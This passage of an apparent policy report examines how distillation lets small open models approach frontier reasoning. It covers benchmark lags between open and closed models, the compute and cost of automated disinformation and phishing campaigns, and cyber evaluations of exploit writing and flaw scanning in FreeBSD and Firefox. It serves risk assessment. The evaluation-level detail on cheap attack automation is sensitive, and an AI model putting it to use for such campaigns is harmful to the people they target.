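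Muennighoff and colleagues got a similar result with a closed teacher. They gathered about 59,000 questions and used Google's API to collect reasoning traces and answers from a Gemini reasoning model. They selected 1,000 of the questions for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It rose to 56.7%, a further gain of two problems out of 30, with budget forcing, in which software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". The Gemini teacher scored 60.0%.

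The choice of examples mattered in this experiment. Sets of 1,000 picked at random, or by length or variety alone, produced scores about 30% worse on AIME, and using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. The 920 examples worked without filtering because they were old AIME problems, and the contest's writers had already done much of the selection for difficulty and quality. Correct answers mattered less, since by the researchers' own grading only 53.6% of the solutions in the set of 1,000 were right.

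A student model can hardly learn contest mathematics from 1,000 solutions when almost half of them are wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained model and the examples bring it out. One of Hu and colleagues' measurements supports this. The base model answered 16.8% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly on an average attempt, but with eight attempts at each problem it solved 46.9% of them at least once. Much of the effect of distillation at this scale is to make a model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

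This makes access to a strong base model at least as important as access to a teacher. These experiments also give little reason to expect 1,000 examples to create a skill the base model has no foundation for. More data still helps in mathematics, with diminishing returns. DeepSeek used about 870 times as many examples as Hu and colleagues on the same base model, and its student scored about 11 points higher on AIME 2024.

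### Students that are too small

Long reasoning traces help large students but can harm very small ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students of different sizes on either long traces or short, simple ones for the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 13.7 points higher with long traces than with short ones, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 7.1 points lower. Students with up to 3 billion parameters also did not consistently benefit from a larger teacher, which resembles the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured in ordinary text prediction.

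DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from long traces and still scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. However, Alibaba had already specialised its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics, and Li and colleagues found that the gap is smaller for such models. DeepSeek also used about a hundred times as many examples as they did. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a general-purpose model of that size would gain in another subject.

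Distilled models can also imitate the style of long reasoning without using it to solve the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes students that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they run out of space, and never give an answer. Li and colleagues partly closed the gap by mixing long traces with short ones, or a large teacher's solutions with a smaller teacher's. A developer with access to several open models can easily do this. The gap therefore makes distillation into phone-sized models less predictable, but it offers little protection at 14 or 32 billion parameters, sizes that still fit on one consumer graphics card.

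### Facts transfer less well than reasoning

A model can be good at mathematics but poor at recalling facts. DeepSeek's tests included SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. OpenAI's o1-mini, sold as a small and cheap reasoning model, scored 7.0% on SimpleQA and 63.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a general model without long reasoning, scored 38.2% on SimpleQA and 9.3% on AIME. DeepSeek's own training produced a similar split. R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME (79.8% against 39.2%), but only about five points higher on SimpleQA (30.1% against 24.9%).

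DeepSeek didn't publish SimpleQA scores for its students, but broader evidence suggests that size limits what a model can know. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions that reasoning can't answer, such as the founding year of a minor institution or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Within the precision of the measurement, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Meanwhile, ever smaller models had gained skills such as reasoning and following instructions.

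A language model has to store any fact it can't work out, and earlier experiments put its capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model could store about 8 gigabytes of facts and R1 about 170. Distillation can't remove this limit. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total parameter count predicts knowledge better than the active count. R1 may therefore store much more knowledge than its 32-billion-parameter student, although both use about the same computation per token.

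Medicine would be a useful test of transfer because it needs both facts and reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares two 7-billion-parameter models after the same medical fine-tuning. The model DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 38.1% on five medical tests, while ordinary Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.8%. The paper attributes the gap to the distilled model's training on mathematics and code. But it says the two models share a base, while DeepSeek lists the distilled model's base as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. That earlier specialisation could account for some or all of the gap. A more reliable finding is that accuracy on four of the five tests depended more closely on whether the facts in the model's reasoning were correct than on how much each step helped.

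Letting a model think longer doesn't supply the missing knowledge either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, including some distilled from R1. A model can use extra thinking to find an error in a calculation, but not to derive a date it never stored.

These limits are weaker protection than they may seem. A small model connected to a search engine or a folder of papers needs only to find and use their contents, not remember them. The storage limit also applies to a model's total knowledge, not to each subject. Eight gigabytes, though small compared with the web, is far larger than the literature on one pathogen, so a developer who wanted a narrow specialist could fine-tune a small model on the relevant texts. Neither DeepSeek's work nor the small-data experiments tested this.

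### Small reasoning models since R1

DeepSeek repeated its procedure in May 2025 with an updated teacher, R1-0528, and a newer base model, Qwen3-8B. According to its model card, the student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, ten points above Alibaba's own version of Qwen3-8B and far above the earlier 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 55.5%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 61.1%, slightly below Alibaba's version. The teacher scored 91.4% on AIME 2024 and 81.0% on GPQA Diamond, so the student was about 5 points behind it in mathematics and 20 points behind in science.

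Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, also from May 2025, describes distillation as the standard way to make the smaller models in that family. Its comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning avoids some of the weaknesses of DeepSeek's. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while a second round of distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours. In this second round, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token, so it got guidance on its own mistakes.

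That method needs the teacher's probabilities, which customers of a closed model usually can't get. Google reported using a similar method for its Gemma 3 models of March 2025, which learned from a larger model's probabilities during pre-training. Both companies have since released newer small models, Gemma 4 from Google and the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families from Alibaba. Both own much larger models that could serve as teachers, so distillation probably contributed to the newer small models too, but benchmark scores can't show how much.

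### Which dangerous tasks resemble these tests

Distillation is easy to carry out and measure on contest problems because the question contains all the necessary information, the solution fits into one long answer, and a computer can check the result in seconds. Quick checking also lets a developer train the teacher by reinforcement learning and then discard its bad traces.

Some cyber tasks resemble contest programming. A model looking for a flaw in a given piece of code already has most of the information it needs, and a computer can test whether an attack on that flaw works. DeepSeek's results make it plausible that a student would gain a good part of a strong teacher's skill at such tasks. But contest programming is an imperfect guide even to ordinary software work. R1 was rated 2029 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, against 1134 for V3, yet it solved only 49.2% of the real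 software problems in a test called SWE-bench Verified, against 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek attributes this to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check takes a long time. This limit applies to one teacher in early 2025, and a student of a teacher that is better at software engineering could do better.

Breaking into a company's network takes a long series of actions, each of which depends on what the last one revealed. R1 could not use tools, and almost all the examples DeepSeek gave its students were a single request and answer. The students' scores are therefore very weak evidence of how well they could do this kind of work. A developer could fine-tune a student on records of a stronger model's actions, just as on its written solutions, but these experiments don't show how well that would work. Small errors would also have many more chances to accumulate.

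Biological weapons work is less like the tasks in these tests. A distilled model may help with the reasoning needed to plan an experiment or work out why one failed, but the work also takes specialised knowledge, which small models have less of unless someone supplies the documents. Checking is slow and expensive because the only full test of a laboratory protocol is to carry it out, so a developer can't easily filter a teacher's mistakes out of the training data. GPQA Diamond includes biology, but its four-option questions are much easier to score than laboratory work, and they don't measure the manual skill needed to grow and handle a pathogen. A distilled model could be useful to a trained biologist who needs help with planning, but much less so to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

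## Benchmark records of how fast small models catch up and what they cost

Public benchmark records show how long small and open models have taken to match frontier models, but not how much of that progress came from distillation rather than from better data and training methods. The delay matters for proliferation whatever its cause, because it is roughly how long a new ability stays with the few companies that can monitor its use.

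### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared frontier models with open models that run on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. To fit the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, they limited the open models to 40 billion parameters, or 28 billion for the previous generation of cards. A model of 40 billion parameters takes up about 22 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to about 4 bits. The model's working memory for 8,000 tokens of text takes another 7 gigabytes, and other software takes about 2.

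The small models' lag was measured as the average time between two trend lines, one fitted to the best small models' scores and the other to the best scores of any model.

| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Composite of several benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
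| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The lag between small and frontier models is longest on LMArena, which has no answer key to train on, although developers can still adjust a model's style to please voters. The lag was shrinking there too, since small models gained about 125 points a year and frontier models gained about 80.

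DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in this data, a level OpenAI's o1-mini had reached four months earlier. It scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, which GPT-4o had reached eight months earlier. The 14-billion-parameter student scored only 48% on GPQA Diamond, 11 points below the figure DeepSeek reported, which shows how much a result can depend on who runs the test. The 8-billion-parameter student, released in May 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, nearly matching the 32-billion-parameter student from four months earlier with a quarter of the parameters.

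Somala and Emberson caution that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. In their data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, level with DeepSeek's much larger student, but its 52% on MMLU-Pro was 22 points below the student's score. Tuning for the benchmark could explain this unevenness, and so could a very small model's limited capacity to store facts.

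The memory estimate also favours small models that write short answers. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which raises the working memory to about 16 gigabytes and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Users can compress the working memory or move part of the model off the card, though moving it slows the model.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work on the subject, included no update of the study. The group's newer data allow a rough check using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3 in April 2025), which puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind. This is only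 one model, and its score has a margin of error of several points, but the comparison gives no sign that the lag has shrunk since 2025.

### Open models of any size

Open models that need a server lag closed models by less. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag at 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and for January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months. The second analysis counts an open model as having caught up when its score is statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

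The most recent figures are from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

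These lags depend heavily on the index. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. The main index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 was unusually good. In June, the hosting company Doubleword extrapolated the trend on that index to a gap of zero around December 3, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). Raschka's figure of 93 days, on a related index, is from that date.

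These are all backward-looking lags, which measure the age of the frontier model that today's best open model matches. Someone worried about a newly discovered danger needs the forward-looking lag, the time until open models match today's frontier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that the trend of Chinese models would reach its level 11 months later, in March 2027. This estimate is much less certain than the backward-looking figures because it relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview and a straight trend line. Developers may also have had their models privately for some time before release, which would give them more time to prepare than release dates suggest.

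### Public and private tests

Most of these comparisons rely on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Each lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. On both, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

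A developer can raise a public score without making the model more useful. Test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may train on very similar questions and keep whichever version scores best. This inflates closed models' scores too, so the difference of about four months reflects only how much more it inflates open models' scores.

Tuning may not account for all of the difference. All the tests that focus on unfamiliar reasoning puzzles are private, and open models may simply be weaker at those puzzles. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests.

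New tests, which developers have had less time to prepare for, also show longer lags than the general indexes. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These longer lags are probably a better guide to how far behind open models are at helping with a weapon, since that task is unlike the questions on a popular leaderboard. Models that fit on one card seem likely to lag by a year or more on unfamiliar tasks, but the 2025 study can't confirm this because it used public tests and user votes.

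### What harmful campaigns need to run

Another way to track small models is to fix a score and measure how small a model can be and still reach it. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, did this with over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests, then, for each date, took the models above a given average and found the 25th percentile of their sizes (a quarter were smaller). For an average of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

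The paper is dated January 2026, but the tenfold figure uses data from no later than February 2025, when Hugging Face ended the leaderboard. The figure describes how quickly small models reached middling performance, since an average of 35% was well below the highest score, 52%. Puri also found large declines at higher scores, but acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

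Puri then estimated how much computing it would take to run four kinds of harmful campaign, each based on a real case, with models of up to 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated output |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 e-mails in 15 to 30 days |
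| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone calls in a relative's voice asking for money | A spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured how much computing each step took on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A simulation randomly varied model sizes and text lengths. Puri then widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for extra work, such as reasoning before each answer, and for more efficient software. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle most of the resulting range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computing than the upper estimate for any campaign.

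These estimates cover the computing needed to run models, which training thresholds don't limit. They assume the models are good enough for the job. Puri says this isn't fully proven for models under 30 billion parameters, but expects them to be good enough soon, if they aren't already. Some experiments Puri cites support this. In one, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised a small image model's faces as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

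Computing was not the main obstacle in the original cases either. The Brexit accounts and the Ubiquiti fraudsters operated before capable language models existed, and in Puri's phishing scenario, the attacker already controls the company's e-mail accounts. The simulation shows that such campaigns are cheap to automate, but it does not measure how much more harm automation would cause.

Puri also concludes that five legitimate workloads each need more computing than any of the campaigns, but the paper's own inputs only partly support this. The disinformation campaign needs between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, assuming about 2 operations per parameter for each token and Puri's ranges for the number of posts, their length and model size. Training a recommendation system needs more (10^18 to 10^19). Predicting the structures of 559 proteins (10^17 to 10^18) falls mostly within the campaign's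 range, and four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car (10^16 to 10^17) falls entirely within it.

A day of call-centre transcription (10^13 to 10^14 operations) and a day of screening e-mails for phishing (10^14 to 10^15) are far below the campaign's range. The paper's e-mail figure is too low, because 1,000 employees with 100 e-mails of 100 tokens each make 10 million tokens, not 800,000. Correcting it gives about 10^16 operations, which is still only at the bottom of the range. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that harmful and legitimate uses overlap too much to be distinguished by the amount of computing they use.

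### Prices for a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The saving per answer can be smaller, because reasoning models write many more tokens.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, from April 2024 to October 2025. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on contest mathematics problems. The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7, but it was based on so few models that the data are consistent with no decline.

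Part of the decline in prices comes from competition between sellers. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues analysed open models separately, since any hosting company can offer them and profit margins should be thin. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems. After adjusting for cheaper chips, the decline was about threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. Prices fell fastest at high levels of performance, by about 31-fold a year in the top group on GPQA Diamond, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Yet the cost of running a benchmark on the newest models stayed level or rose, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

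The Brexit campaign had about 65,000 posts, or about 4.9 million tokens at 75 tokens each. Generating that many posts with GPT-4 in early 2023, when OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens, would have cost about $585. By Puri's comparison, GPT-4.1 performs about as well on many benchmarks at a fifteenth of the price, which would reduce the cost to about $39.

The same job could run on a home graphics card. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B, compressed to about 20 gigabytes, generates at least 30 tokens a second on a 24-gigabyte card. This is plausible, because the card has to read the whole model for each token, so a card that reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second could generate at most 50 tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second, the posts would take 45 hours. The electricity would cost about $4, assuming the computer draws 500 watts and the price is 17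 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A $2,500 card would become cheaper than the rented service after about 70 such jobs. A wrongdoer might still prefer the card sooner, because no provider could see the requests or close the account. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each post, the rented job would cost about $1,080 and the card would need 52 days, though writing several posts at once could save much of that time.

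### Small, cheap to train and open

Most leading open models are far too large for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's product site (Kimi, 2026). Storing them at 4 bits each would still take the memory of about 47 RTX 5090 cards. The short lags for open models of any size therefore apply to companies, governments and well-funded groups with servers, or to people who rent from them, while the lag of up to a year or more applies to individuals using their own hardware.

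Many of these large models nevertheless took little computation to train, because they are mixture-of-experts models with few active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. All the models in the table have open weights, and the compute figures are from Epoch AI, except GLM-5's.

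| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Memory at 4 bits (gigabytes) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31 | 3 | 17 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 33 | 18 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 540 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 400 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 220 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A model's size and openness are poor guides to which side of a compute threshold it is on. Qwen3-32B fits on one gaming graphics card but took more than twice as much compute to train as Kimi K2, which is 30 times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is about as large as Qwen3-32B but took about a tenth as much compute, because only 3 billion of its parameters are active. Llama 3.1 405B is open, but its training compute is above the European threshold.

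The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion active parameters, up from 32 billion for GLM-4.5. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion, so the formula gives about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly two-thirds of the European threshold. Any further training that Z.ai did on the same base for later models, such as GLM-5.3, would add to the total.

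Kimi K3 may be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K2, it uses about 90 billion per token, and training it on 18.6 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. That is only a fifth more text than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

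## Tests of cyber and biological capability

Hacking takes several skills, and a model can have one without the others. One is recognising a flaw when shown the faulty lines of code. Another is finding the flaw unaided in a large program, without raising more false alarms than people can check. A third is writing an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Breaking into a company's network takes all of these plus a long series of decisions. Small open models recognise flaws well, but the evidence that they can do the rest is much weaker.

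### Large open models

Government testers have concentrated on the strongest open models, which are far too large to run on a home computer. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models on hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

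The main part of the study consisted of 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. The easiest 18 need only a general technical background, while the hardest 8 typically need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

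The open models did worse on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders, so even a complete attack would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

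The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 for either version of Opus, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5, but the extra runs help only if some get past the step where the others stall.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with stronger closed models, and the results show that exam scores are a poor guide to hacking ability. On the science exam GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. But on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview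 scored 57.2%.

The matched model, Opus 4.6, could rarely write exploits. Anthropic reports that it turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag does not predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

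GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, narrowed this gap somewhat. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks and that its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Both versions use the same base model, so the improvement came entirely from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

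In October 2026, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its cyber index, the source of the six-to-seven-month lag mentioned earlier. Epoch AI also tested whether the model could use security fixes to build exploits when Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the source code but not yet shipped them to users. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

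This experiment tested exploitation, not discovery, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. The result still weakens the argument that old models become less useful to attackers as defenders repair their software. Attackers can learn from each repair about a flaw that remains in every computer that hasn't yet received the update, and they can now use an open model to exploit it for about the price of a laptop.

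Open models are also improving at long attacks. In one test suite from the security company Irregular, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of challenges but solved none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable, because it kept track of a long attack and recovered from failed approaches. On Irregular's hardest set, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

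All these models are open, but none is small. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and its lighter Flash version has 321 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Neither AISI nor CAISI included a model that fits on one consumer graphics card in these studies. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey that found only about a quarter of academic papers on AI hacking tested local or small models.

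### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

The best-known tests of small models come from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it highlighted a 17-year-old flaw that the model had found and exploited by itself in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The flaw could give an outsider complete control of a machine.

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, gave eight cheaper models the faulty function on its own, with a short explanation of where its input came from. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that all eight recognised the flaw and rated it high or critical. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters (3.6 billion active) that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

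The models differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation, and Kimi K2 came close. The models that fit on one consumer graphics card did worse. Gemma 4 31B explained part of the problem, gpt-oss-20b missed it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe. Although gpt-oss-120b is cheap to run on rented hardware because it has only 5.1 billion active parameters, it is not a small model. It needs about 65 gigabytes of memory even when compressed.

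Soon after Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then repeated the test three times with each version. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b found the original flaw every time, but they also called the repaired code faulty every time, so they gave no sign that they could tell the two versions apart. Fort acknowledges that the prompt, which suggested that something was wrong, probably encouraged them to answer "yes".

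Fort also asked the models how someone could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The models gave plausible outlines, but none included the solution Mythos Preview had used for the hardest part. Fort did not test their alternatives, so the outlines are much weaker evidence of capability than a working exploit would be.

The security company Semgrep objected that Fort had already done the hard part by choosing the code, and that the prompts described how the flaws worked. Its researchers gave five models either a whole file or a single function, simply told them to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that no model reliably found either flaw in a whole file. GPT-5.4 did best on the FreeBSD file, naming the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time when given only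 the function.

Semgrep's experiment supports the objection that choosing which code to show a model makes the task much easier. Semgrep tested none of the small models Fort had used, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about small models. The strongest closed models in the comparison also failed on whole files, so the result reflects the simple prompt as much as the difference between cheap and expensive models.

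### Finding flaws without being told where to look

AISLE's next experiment addressed part of the objection. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that examines every file in a codebase in three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where it receives untrusted input. The model then looks for common types of flaw, using the briefing and some worked examples. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence against it.

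Fort ran this program on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code, which took ten hours. It reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort's team then used stronger coding assistants and human review to check the 30 to 40 that the program rated most likely to be real. Several were real and previously unreported. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100.

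These discoveries came from gpt-5.4-nano, which is small and cheap by OpenAI's standards. Because the model is closed, the experiment does not show that someone could do the same work without OpenAI being able to observe it. Fort tested open models only on individual files known to contain a flaw. The table gives the number of correct results for the three open models in both of Fort's articles.

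| Test | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty FreeBSD function alone: flaw reported | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Repaired function alone: no flaw reported | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole faulty file, with the program: flaw reported | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole repaired file, with the program: flaw not reported | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Whole file with the 26-year-old flaw: flaw reported | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

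Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the program seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b, which stopped reporting the repaired flaw. Fort's program probably explains much of the difference from Semgrep's results on whole files, because it told the model what kinds of flaw to look for and could report several, whereas Semgrep asked an open question and required the right answer to be the main finding. But Fort expects the program would miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

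In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar describes an independent rerun that came closer to a real search. It used Fort's program with two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on the roughly 50 files in the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw. Neither run reported the flaw. Gemma cited a safety check that wasn't in the code. gpt-oss-20b described the flaw correctly in one of three reviews but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the program discarded the finding.

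Repeating the relevant step changed the result. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the faulty file, including five by a compressed copy of the model on a local machine. gpt-oss-20b kept its own finding in 11 of 14 repeat reviews. But clearbluejar knew which file to scan again. Someone looking for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the whole search, and each repeat would add false alarms.

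Those false alarms were the larger problem. Gemma's search produced 30 findings, which clearbluejar checked by hand. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. At that rate, Fort's full FreeBSD scan would have produced about 21,000 findings, although much of that code is less exposed to attackers than the part clearbluejar searched. Having the model also check whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw reduced the 30 findings to 5. This check kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five trials in which clearbluejar included it. The whole project cost about $12, mostly for hosted copies of the two models.

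False alarms are a bigger problem when a model struggles to write exploits because, as Semgrep points out, a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A model that can write exploits could check its own findings automatically. Otherwise, a person or a stronger model has to check them. Small models can save an expert a lot of reading, but these experiments don't show that they could replace the expert.

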